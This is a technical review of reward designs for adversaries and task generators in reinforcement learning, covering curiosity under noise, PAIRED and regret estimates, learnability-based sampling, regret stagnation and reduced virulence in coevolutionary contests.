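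After each action, one network summarizes whatever was random about the outcome. Another network uses this summary, the situation and the action to reconstruct the outcome. The reward is the reconstruction error plus a term that grows with the amount of information the summary contains about the situation and the action. Without this second term, the summary could be a copy of the outcome, and the reward would be zero everywhere. For a coin toss, the summary "heads" allows a perfect reconstruction and contains no information about the situation or the action, so both terms fall to zero.

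In the maze with random pixels on demand, the agent with this reward explored as well as it did without noise. It also explored most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game, when the researchers made the controls unreliable, while the agent with the ordinary prediction-error reward made almost no progress. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward vanishes on pure noise if the networks can represent the world exactly and are perfectly trained. Real networks may not meet those conditions, and the maze results come from only three runs per setting.

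### The repairs side by side

Hou and colleagues compared several rewards on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In a noisy version of the task, an extra control let the agent freeze the car and receive random observations.

| What the agent earns reward for | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative loss |
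|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The fourth reward, a fix by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, has the model also predict how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that amount from the error. It works only as well as the noise estimate. Hou and colleagues tested it separately on handwritten digits, where the reward took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding noise, compared with about 150 for learning progress.

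The last row shows that noise can badly damage a reward that works very well without it. The evidence for choosing learning progress over an ensemble is much weaker. The ensemble visited more cells without noise. With noise it trailed by six points, which is small compared with the reported spread of the five learning-progress runs (±14.6 points).

### Adversarial Surprise

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) keeps the noise in the reward but trains a second policy to escape it. The two policies, Explore and Control, take turns operating one agent. A simple model, reset each episode, estimates the probability of each observation. Control receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward, so it does best by reaching familiar, predictable surroundings. Explore receives the negative of Control's reward. Both rewards depend only on what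 the agent observes during Control's turn, so Explore gains nothing from watching a noisy television that Control can switch off or walk away from.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this game makes the agent explore widely. The proof splits the unpredictability of the observations (their entropy) into two parts:

entropy of observations = entropy of the states visited + average entropy of the observations within a state.

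A television adds to the second part. If Control can always reach a quiet state before its turn ends, it can keep that part at its minimum, and Explore can earn more only by taking the agent to a greater variety of places. The agent then gets within one turn's travel of every state. This guarantee would not apply in a building where every room has a television that nobody can switch off. The proof also assumes that no two states ever produce the same observation, and that the agent can return from any quiet state to the places from which that state can be reached.

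In simulated buildings with dark rooms and flashing lights, the agent visited more rooms than agents using random network distillation or a reward for avoiding surprise, which tended to stay in the dark. It also beat the Alice and Bob scheme of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, because with flashing lights Alice could end on a random pattern that Bob could not reproduce.

In a two-room experiment, Control first learned to leave the noisy room for the dark one. Explore then learned to take the agent to the far end of the noisy room, so that Control could not get back in time. Control responded by shutting the door while the agent was in the dark room. The weakness Explore had found in Control's behaviour was that Control could not calm some situations down in time. Finding what a particular model predicts wrongly is a different goal and needs a different reward.

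### Betting at the model's own odds

Schmidhuber (1997) proposed a system in which two policies agree on an experiment with a yes/no outcome and bet against each other if their predictions differ. The winner takes the loser's stake. If both give a coin a 0.5 chance of heads, they don't bet. The target model's own probabilities can also set the odds for a bet. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) develops this idea into a general method for testing probabilities.

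If the model gives an event probability v, the adversary may pay v for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The profit is y − v, the signed error from the maze example. Its average is p − v, which is zero if the model is right. The one-sided reward max(0, y − v) is the profit on the same ticket with every loss refunded, and those refunds are why the adversary kept earning reward from the coin. An adversary that suspects the model of overestimating the probability can buy tickets on the opposite outcome for 1 − v each.

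A bettor who plays many rounds has to decide how much to stake. Suppose that the bettor believes the true probability is q, and each round puts a fraction q of their wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no". Their wealth is multiplied by q/v after a yes and by (1 − q)/(1 − v) after a no. Shafer points out that this factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability that the bettor gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability that the model gave to it. The logarithm of wealth grows fastest, on average, when q equals the true p, and the growth per round is then

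p ln(p/v) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − v)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

If the model gives a 0.1 chance and the truth is 0.3, a yes triples the bettor's wealth and a no leaves 78% of it. The expected growth is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats per round, or about 17%, which multiplies the starting stake by 100 in about 30 rounds. Betting everything on "yes" would bring a higher average profit, but with a 70% chance of losing everything in the first round. An adversary's reward should therefore be the logarithm of its wealth rather than the wealth itself.

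The three rewards below rank the same cases very differently.

| True probability | Model's probability | Average squared error | Average reward for "higher than predicted" | Best bettor's growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.154 |

Squared error rewards an agent as much for finding the coin as for finding the model that is wrong by a factor of three. Betting on the coin, however, offers no long-run growth. A bettor who backed one side more heavily would still break even on average, but over many rounds their wealth would almost certainly shrink.

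Winnings count as evidence against a model because a correct model is hard to beat. If its probabilities are right, no strategy changes the bettor's expected wealth, so someone who starts with 1 still has an expected wealth of 1 after any number of rounds. Because their wealth can't fall below zero, the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, since a higher chance would push expected wealth above 1. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention, and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

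This remains true if the adversary chooses each case after seeing all the earlier results. In Shafer's example, a sceptic starts with $1 and bets against a weather forecaster, on rain one day and temperature the next, never risking more than that dollar and its winnings. If the sceptic has $1,000 after a year or two, the forecaster's probabilities are bad. But the final total has to be compared with all the money put in. A tester who opens 20 accounts with $1 each, loses the money in 19 and turns the last dollar into $20 has only broken even.

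The method needs a model that states probabilities, an adversary that bets before the outcome is revealed, and a reliable way to settle the bets. If the judges wrongly accept some claims, as they could in Beat the Machine, an adversary can win against a perfectly accurate classifier. It can also win if it has information that the model lacks. Someone who peeks at a covered coin will beat a model that gives heads a 0.5 chance, but this doesn't show that 0.5 was a bad estimate for anyone who had not looked. An adversary that can influence the outcome has a similar advantage.

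Betting alone gives an adversary no reason to look for a second weakness. As long as the model stays the same, the adversary can earn reward every round by betting on the same case where the model's odds are wrong, so the designer has to limit repeat bets or retrain the model. A target model that only acts, such as a driving program, offers no odds to bet against, so the adversary's reward has to be based on how well the target performs.

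## Theory: paying for regret instead of failure

When a target model acts without stating predictions, the simplest reward for the adversary is the failure reward. If the target model solves a task with probability p, the adversary receives an average reward of 1 − p per attempt. This is highest when p = 0, and the surest way to get there is to set an impossible task, such as a maze with no exit. The target model cannot learn to solve such a task, so p stays at 0 and the adversary has no incentive to set anything else.

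A designer could add a check that rejects impossible tasks, but finding out whether a task has a solution can be as hard as solving it. The designer could instead change the reward so that it is zero for impossible tasks.

### Setting a task by doing it

The asymmetric self-play of Sukhbaatar and colleagues avoids impossible tasks by having Alice carry out each task before Bob attempts it. They argue that Bob ends up taking the fastest route on every task. Suppose neither player can improve alone. Then Alice earns nothing, because if she earned something on a task, Bob would be slower than her on it and could improve. If Bob were still slow on some task that Alice never sets, she could earn a reward by setting it and doing it by the fastest route, which contradicts the assumption that neither player can improve alone.

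The second step assumes that Alice can switch to any task immediately. In practice, training changes her policy gradually, and her reward encourages her to find the single hardest task for Bob rather than cover all the hard ones. When the two controlled a simulated swimming worm, Alice developed a preferred direction, and Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

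Alice still trained Bob better than a random policy did. In a corridor with 25 positions, the researchers replaced her with a policy that moved left or right at random. This helped Bob at the very start but then held him back, because he never had to make a long journey. The real Alice set short journeys first and longer ones as he improved.

Alice has to work within the environment she is given, however, so she can't build Bob a new maze.

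### PAIRED: adding a second solver

The reward for an adversary that builds mazes needs to depend on what was possible in each maze. Regret does, because it is the best attainable return minus the target model's return. For a task that can only succeed or fail, regret equals p* − p, where p* is the best chance of success any agent could have and p is the target model's chance. Regret is therefore zero when the task is impossible.

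The best attainable return is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it by training a second solver. Their method, PAIRED, has three agents:

- The adversary builds the maze.
- The target model, which they call the protagonist, tries to solve it.
- The *antagonist*, an ally of the adversary, tries to solve the same maze.

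Both solvers make several attempts, and the estimate is

regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (target model's average return).

The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the target model trains to lower it. The solvers can also train on the ordinary maze reward, which worked better in some of the experiments.

The estimate also encourages the adversary to start with easy mazes. In these experiments, a solver that reached the exit earned 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and one that failed earned 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the target model fails in two mazes. If the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 125, the adversary earns 0.91 for the first and 0.55 for the second. It therefore earns the most by building the easiest maze the target model can't solve. Once the target model also solves that maze in 25 steps, the adversary's reward for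 it drops to zero, and the adversary has to build a harder one.

### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the target model follows a *minimax-regret* policy, meaning that its largest regret on any task is as small as possible. First, the three agents must be at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its policy alone. Second, the adversary and the antagonist must be unable to raise the regret by changing their policies together. The pair then acts as one player in a zero-sum game against the target model, so the result follows from the standard theorem for such games.

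If the second condition fails, the theory guarantees only that the target model does at least as well as the antagonist on every task at equilibrium, because it could always copy the antagonist. This guarantee is of little use if the antagonist is weak. As *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out, PAIRED then minimises regret only relative to the antagonist's policy. For example, if neither solver can get through a spiral maze, the adversary gets no reward for building one, just as it would get none for a maze with no exit.

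A target model facing an adversary that minimises its return maximises its worst return. Minimising its largest regret instead can give a very different policy. Dennis and colleagues compare a policy that earns 0 on each of two tasks with one that earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The first policy has the better worst return, although it never succeeds at either task. Its regret on the first task is 100, while the second policy's largest regret is 1.

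Training on random tasks can also produce a policy that fails on some of them. In another of their examples, one policy earns 75 on each of five tasks, which counts as success. Five other policies each earn 100 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different task. These policies average 80, so an agent that maximises its average return would choose one of them. An agent that minimises its maximum regret would choose the policy that always succeeds, whose largest regret is 25.

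"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that minimax regret always chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. The paper's maze reward does not meet the second condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and 1 and failures earn 0, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread among successes is 0.9. With this reward, minimising regret could favour a policy that fails on long mazes over one that solves every maze slowly.

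### The original maze results

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a 13 × 13 grid. The adversary placed the target model, the exit and up to 50 walls, and the target model could see only a small area around itself. They compared PAIRED with random placement and with an adversary whose reward was the negative of the target model's return. With either alternative, the target model never progressed to longer mazes. With PAIRED, the shortest routes through the mazes it solved grew to about 15 steps.

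The trained models were then tested on mazes that a person had designed. The PAIRED model did clearly better than the others but still failed most of the time. On a maze called Labyrinth, it succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the model trained against the return-minimising adversary and none for the model trained on random mazes. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

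In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The researchers gradually raised the adversary's maximum force until it equalled the robot's strength. From then on, the return-minimising adversary made the task impossible and held the robot's reward at zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

Regret removes the incentive to set impossible tasks, but it does not help an adversary that starts with them. In one version of the maze experiment, the adversary filled in the grid square by square, and the average solved route fell from about 15 steps to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this adversary started out building mostly impossible mazes. Impossible mazes all have zero regret, so the reward would not have shown which walls to remove.

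An adversary can also raise the regret estimate without finding a hard task, because the estimate depends on how the two solvers differ. In a car-racing simulation, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues replaced the fixed antagonist with the best-performing agent in a pair or a larger population. Both versions did worse than the original, perhaps because the adversary no longer had a fixed partner to cooperate with.

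### Estimating regret from the target model's own record

Other methods estimate regret from the target model's own attempts, without the antagonist. Researchers use these estimates mainly to rank randomly generated tasks and decide which to repeat.

One is Jiang and colleagues' positive value loss, which counts only returns above the value function's prediction. At each step k, the prediction error is

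δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ),

where rₖ is the reward at that step, V(sₖ) is the predicted total from the current situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if the step went better than predicted. The score for an episode of T steps is

positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ).

The inner sum is an *advantage estimate*, which measures how much better the rest of the episode went than predicted at step t. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of distant errors.

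Positive value loss is an odd stand-in for regret because it counts only outcomes that are better than the target model expected. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that a challenging task would usually turn out worse than expected. If the target model always fails in a maze and correctly predicts failure, the score is zero, whether or not the maze has an exit.

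The second estimate replaces the outcome of the current attempt with the best return so far:

best-return estimate = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

Here R_max is the highest return that the target model has achieved on the task. After a single success, the score stays high until the value function predicts that success will be routine. But before the first success, R_max is zero, and the score again does not distinguish a difficult but solvable maze from one without an exit. *PACE* (2026) adds that estimates based on actual returns avoid the value function's bias but have high variance and require a lot of computation.

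Mead and colleagues' own estimate uses the most promising moment in an attempt. Suppose the target model predicts a 0.3 chance of success at the start of a maze, reaches a spot where it predicts 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn and fails. If nothing in the maze is random and the predictions are right, some policy could have reached the same spot and then succeeded with probability 0.8. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The full score averages many such comparisons along the route, using later outcomes to judge how well the target model actually did.

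An overoptimistic value function could give an impossible maze a high score, so the score is set to zero if the target model has never solved the maze. This check also rejects solvable mazes that are still too hard for the target model. In mazes that required the target model to fetch a key and unlock a door, replaying high-scoring tasks worked much better with this estimate than with either of the two older ones.

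On a single-step task, positive value loss is the one-sided reward max(0, y − v), where y is the outcome and v the prediction. Mead and colleagues' estimate becomes, up to a constant factor, the opposite reward, max(0, v − y). When the prediction is accurate, both rewards average p(1 − p), so the change of direction makes no difference.

### Learnability

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) deliberately choose p(1 − p) to define a task's *learnability*, where p is the target model's chance of solving the task. They justify the formula in three ways. First, p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Second, the product is the variance of the outcome, so it is highest when the target model's performance is least consistent. Third, the formula can be derived from a simple model of learning.

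That derivation comes from Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They consider an agent that has to choose between two actions. One succeeds with probability p* and the other never does. If the agent currently succeeds with probability p, one training step moves its parameters towards their ideal values by an average of

2ηp(1 − p/p*),

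where η is the learning rate. They propose choosing the task with the highest p(p* − p), which is the chance of success multiplied by the regret.

This becomes learnability when p* = 1. Tzannetos and colleagues did not know p* in their experiments, so they set it to 1 for every task, reasoning that an ideal agent should succeed at all of them. They acknowledge that 1 could be a poor choice for tasks where even the best agent would usually fail.

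Two experiments also show that a failure reward can do badly even when the tasks are possible. The agent had to steer an object through a gate in one, and rearrange a grid with a sequence of commands in the other. Each method chose tasks from a fixed pool.

| How the method chose tasks | Success rate, gate tasks | Success rate, grid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability, with p measured from extra attempts | 84% | 76% |
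| Learnability, with p taken from the value function | 71% | 71% |
| At random | 36% | 64% |
| Favouring tasks with a high success rate | 50% | 11% |
| Favouring tasks with a high failure rate | 1% | 1% |

An agent that almost always fails gets almost no rewarded attempts to learn from, even if every task is solvable. Measuring p directly gave the best results but took 17 to 34 times as many simulated steps as using the value function.

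### Four tasks compared

The differences between these rewards are easiest to see when the target model's predictions are accurate, so that v = p. Suppose the target model always solves task A and solves task B half the time, while a more skilled agent would always solve B. Task C is impossible. In task D, the target model has to predict a fair coin toss, so no agent could win more than half the time.

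| Task | p | Best possible, p* | Failure reward | Regret | One-sided reward | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solved half the time for lack of skill | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | positive |
| C: impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The failure reward is highest for the impossible task. The one-sided reward and learnability both exclude that task, but they score tasks B and D the same because they depend only on what the target model predicts and achieves, which is the same for both tasks. Tzannetos and colleagues' original formula, p(p* − p), would give 0.25 for task B and zero for task D, but setting p* to 1 removes this difference.

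Learning progress in the table means a rise in the target model's skill. A fall in its prediction error would be a misleading measure. As the chance of success rises from 10% to 50%, the average squared error of an accurate prediction rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so an adversary rewarded for reducing the error would lose reward as the target model improved.

Only regret and learning progress pick out task B alone, and both are hard to measure. Practical estimates of regret can be too high for the coin toss. Once the target model has won a single toss, R_max is 1 and the best-return estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for task B. PAIRED subtracts the target model's average from the antagonist's best, and in ten tosses the antagonist will almost certainly win at least one, so this estimate is also close to 0.5. Using the best attempt makes sense in a maze where nothing is random, since one success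 proves that a route exists, but in a game of chance it counts the antagonist's luck as skill. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that misestimated regret can lead the task generator to favour tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness.

### When regret cannot be reduced

Even exact regret avoids rewarding the adversary for failures due to chance only if the chance event happens during the attempt. Suppose the coin is already under a cup and the adversary chose which side is up. If it chose heads, the best policy for that task is to say "heads", which always wins. A target model that can't see the coin wins half the time, so its regret is 0.5, and training can't reduce it.

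Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call the result *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They describe a T-shaped maze in which the target model walks up a corridor and has to turn left or right, with no sign of where the exit is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whichever side the exit is on. Always turning left would cut the regret to 0 when the exit is on the left but raise it to 2 when the exit is on the right.

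The adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes is never above 0.9, so the adversary ends up using only the T-mazes, half with the exit on the left and half with it on the right. The target model learns nothing more from the T-mazes and no longer practises the mazes in which it could improve.

Minimax regret permits this outcome. A target model that guesses in T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze has a maximum regret of 1, and no policy can get a lower maximum. The guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish it from a target model that guesses in T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze. Learnability doesn't solve the problem either, because a T-maze in which the target model guesses has p = 0.5, which gives the highest possible score.

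Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, repeats the game in stages. The first stage is the ordinary regret game. The method then fixes the target model's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks the adversary chose, and removes those tasks from the adversary's options. The adversary and target model play again on the remaining tasks, and the target model may change its behaviour only in situations it can distinguish from the earlier ones. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the largest regret on the remaining tasks.

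In one experiment, Beukman and colleagues used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives -1. The adversary can show the target model which lever is correct or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. A target model that guesses when the answer is hidden has an average regret of about 19.7, while the regret with the answer visible can't exceed 2. They compared ReMiDi with an existing method that replays tasks with high regret, and gave both methods the exact regret. The existing method trained its model almost entirely on games where the answer was hidden. Neither method's model did better than chance on those games, as expected. When the answer was visible, the model trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while the other still chose roughly at random.

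The same thing happened with four simulated walking robots. The adversary could disturb the robot's movements or make it guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. When walking undisturbed, the robots scored between 193 and 344 with ReMiDi. With the existing method, two had negative scores and the best scored 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that training could not reduce. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on all the tasks and because researchers use imperfect estimates of regret. ReMiDi also requires knowing which tasks the target model cannot distinguish. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

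### Which rewards let training settle

The guarantees for PAIRED and ReMiDi both depend on the agents reaching an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one. Both sides are neural networks, and no general theory ensures that two networks training against each other will converge.

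The much simpler adversary has a fixed list of tasks and adjusts only the probability of choosing each one. It maximizes the average score of the chosen tasks plus α times the entropy of the probabilities, which rewards it for spreading its choices. For given scores, the best probability for each task is proportional to e^(score/α). The entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks tasks uniformly at random.

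The entropy term also limits regret stagnation. If a T-maze has a regret of 1 and an ordinary maze has a regret of 0.9, the adversary chooses the T-maze about 2.7 times as often when α = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when α = 0.01. Beukman and colleagues accept that more entropy would help, but point out that the adversary would still spend much of its time on tasks from which the model learns nothing.

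Monette and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the target model, training will at some point produce a policy that small changes can barely improve, even against the adversary's best response. This may not be the final policy. The proof covers two scores, regret and the negative of the target model's return. They differ only by the best attainable return, which the target model can't affect, so under both scores the adversary gains exactly what the target model loses. Since the proof also holds for the negative return, which is a failure reward, convergence alone is no evidence that the adversary has settled on useful tasks.

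The proof does not cover learnability, because rewarding the adversary for it does not make the game zero-sum. When a target model's chance of success improves from 10% to 50%, the learnability of the task rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so both the target and the adversary gain.

Monette and colleagues used learnability in their experiments anyway, and extended it to tasks with more than two outcomes. The score of a task becomes

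σ_task × N(μ_task; μ, σ²),

where σ_task is the standard deviation of the target model's returns on the task and μ_task is their average. N is the height of a bell curve fitted to the average returns of all the tasks. It lowers the score of tasks that are unusually easy or hard for the target model. Without it, some tasks on which agents did very badly would have scored highly because their returns varied so much. The formula is meant for deterministic environments, where the variation comes from the target model's own behaviour. In a game of chance, it would have the same trouble with coin flips as the original.

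Which score worked better depended on the tasks. In simple mazes, where the researchers could calculate exact regret, their method produced the most robust target model when it used regret. In a more varied set of grid tasks, where they could not, it clearly outperformed earlier methods only when it used learnability.

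## Controlled experiments in small simulated tasks

The effect of a reward is easiest to isolate in small simulated tasks, where an experimenter can change the reward and keep everything else the same. A program can check whether a small maze has an exit, and a researcher can run a model through it often enough to measure its chance of success accurately. If two models' training differs only in the rule for choosing mazes, a consistent difference in skill must come from that rule. Such experiments are good evidence of cause and effect but weak evidence about larger systems. For example, random generation often produces useful small mazes by luck, and a method that relies on this may fail on larger mazes.

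### Evolving sorting networks and their test cases

In 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis published an early experiment with an evolving adversary. He evolved *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible, and the best one then known used 60. Correctness is easy to check, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers.

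Hillis's program copied the better sorting networks in a population, with random changes, over many generations. The best network it produced needed 65 comparisons. He then added a second population, made up of small sets of test cases that were rewarded when a network failed to sort them. As the networks improved, test cases that they could all sort died out and harder ones took their place. The best network from this version needed 61 comparisons. The reward could not favor impossible test cases, because every list of numbers can be sorted.

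Contests of this kind can stall in two ways. In *cycling*, the target models all fix a weakness, and the adversaries that exploit it die out because adversaries are scored only against the current target models. The target models can then lose the fix without penalty, and the weakness returns. In *disengagement*, one population wins every contest. All the winners then have the same score, and so do all the losers, so selection cannot favor any member of a population over another, and both populations drift at random.

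Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied both failures in toy problems. For cycling, they used a game in which target models had to match an adversary's string of 100 bits. If the adversary had mostly ones, the game usually counted only the positions of its ones, and if it had mostly zeros, only the positions of its zeros. The target models accumulated ones, the adversaries switched to zeros, the target models followed, and the cycle repeated. An adversary with an even mixture was generally the hardest to match, but the populations kept moving away from an even mixture to exploit their current opponents.

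The experiment on disengagement used strings that started as 100 zeros, and the string with more ones won. Mutations favoured the adversaries by producing a one 75% of the time, against 50% for the target models. The algorithm used only wins and losses, but the experimenters could measure each string's true quality by counting its ones. In a typical run, the populations disengaged from about generation 250 to generation 500 and drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the adversaries and 50 for the target models.

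### Reduced virulence

The remedy is a reward that pays most for a win rate below 100%. Cartlidge and Bullock took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not survive long enough to reproduce. Let x be an adversary's win rate divided by that of the best adversary in the same generation. Its reward is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so the reward peaks at x = λ and falls on either side.

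| Win rate relative to the best adversary | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which is four times the formula for learnability. But learnability uses one model's success rate over repeated attempts at one task, while x comes from one adversary's contests against several target models.

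Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the long breakdown, using the same random seed, but changed λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250. The breakdown did not happen. When they used λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up with more ones than either would have reached alone. At lower values, the populations tended to settle into a close contest at a mediocre level. The formula can't end a complete disengagement, because when every adversary wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all earn the same reward.

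A more familiar way to keep a population varied is to split one point among all the adversaries that beat a given opponent, which favours those that beat opponents few others can. In the matching game, this encouraged each population to divide into groups with different mediocre strategies, whereas reduced virulence resisted that outcome. *Caring versus Sharing* notes that earlier researchers on a different problem had needed to restrain their adversaries even though they already split the points. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) applied reduced virulence to sorting networks, the kind of problem Hillis studied, and the results suggested that it could help beyond toy examples.

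### Regret estimates that followed the success rate

Replay methods repeat the random tasks with the highest estimated regret instead of training an adversary. Some versions also mutate the tasks they have stored. Rutherford and colleagues examined which tasks are selected under the two most common regret estimates, positive value loss and the best-return estimate.

Their main test was a simulated robot that has to drive to a goal on an 11-metre-square map without hitting anything. It senses the direction of the goal and the distance to obstacles within six metres. The researchers collected 2,500 maps for a trained robot, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of success rates. On a solvable map, regret is roughly 1 − p, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate p rises. The best-return estimate rose slightly instead. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability,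 but it was so noisy that maps the robot had already mastered scored as highly as maps it solved only sometimes.

They also recorded which maps each method stored for training.

| How the method chose maps | Average success rate | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Best-return estimate | 84% | 0.02 |
| Positive value loss, with mutation | 94% | 0.01 |
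| Best-return estimate, with mutation | 97% | 0.01 |
| At random | 69% | 0.01 |
| Highest learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The maps selected using the regret estimates were hardly more learnable than random ones. Random maps had low average learnability because most were either always or never solved, and most of the selected maps were always solved.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. The robot sees only part of the map, so it often cannot tell whether the route ahead is easy or hard. On a single-step task, positive value loss averages p(1 − v), where p is the success rate and v is the predicted value. This equals learnability when v is accurate. But if all the maps look alike at first and the value function gives each of them v = 0.7, the score is proportional to the success rate, so a map that the robot always solves scores 0.3 and one that it solves half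 the time scores 0.15.

The best-return estimate has a similar fault. When v is the same for every map, it gives 0.3 to any map the robot has solved at least once, including those it has mastered. More training may not help, because if the robot can't distinguish the maps, the best prediction it can make is the average over all of them.

### Sampling by learnability

Sampling for Learnability, proposed by Rutherford and colleagues, measures p directly instead of using the value function. In the robot task, it drew 5,000 random maps after every 50 training updates, ran the current policy on all of them, and kept the 100 with the highest p(1 − p). The robot trained only on those 100 maps until the next draw.

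Regret methods are supposed to improve a model's worst-case performance, but earlier researchers had mostly tested their models on a few hand-designed mazes, which measure it poorly. Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable maps and ran each trained model ten times on every map. They then took the maps on which that model did worst, such as the worst 1%, ran it on those maps again, and reported only the new success rate. The second run is necessary because some maps would be among the worst through bad luck, so the first results would make the model look less reliable than it is.

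Across all 10,000 maps, the methods were about equally successful. On the worst maps, the robot trained with learnability did clearly better than those trained with the regret estimates or on random maps. The same happened in ordinary mazes, even though most methods had done about equally well on the hand-designed mazes. When the researchers halved the maximum number of obstacles, the advantage disappeared in the mazes but remained in the robot task, where steering is difficult even on an open map.

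Further comparisons point to the score itself as the cause:

- **Near-exact regret.** The researchers replaced learnability with 1 − p and allowed only solvable maps, which made the score close to true regret. The resulting robot matched the one trained with learnability. When they allowed impossible maps as well, the same formula became a plain failure reward and performed poorly.
- **Swapped scores.** Learnability improved the older replay methods, and positive value loss made the new method worse.
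- **Other curves.** A score that treated all maps equally, except those the robot always or never solved, did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the regret estimates. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving out those two groups. Moving the peak from a success rate of 50% to 60% helped slightly, while moving it to 99% did badly.

Measuring p takes many extra attempts, but a fast simulator can run them quickly. A training run for the robot took about 46 minutes with this method, compared with 42 for ordinary replay. The method would take much longer with a slow simulator or a physical robot. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of algorithm-discovery tasks, builds its environment-design tasks on the code for Sampling for Learnability and lists regret, positive value loss and learnability as possible rewards.

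### Adding prediction error to the score

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to repair the regret estimate instead of replacing it. They argue that positive value loss covers mistakes about how valuable a situation is, but omits mistakes about what an action will lead to. They therefore train a second network to predict the next observation, and score each task as

positive value loss + α × average prediction error.

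A bonus called "co-learnability" favors tasks that seem to help with others. It measures how much the scores of the replayed tasks fall in the next round of training. This is a crude measure of learning progress because the formula gives the same credit to every task in the preceding round.

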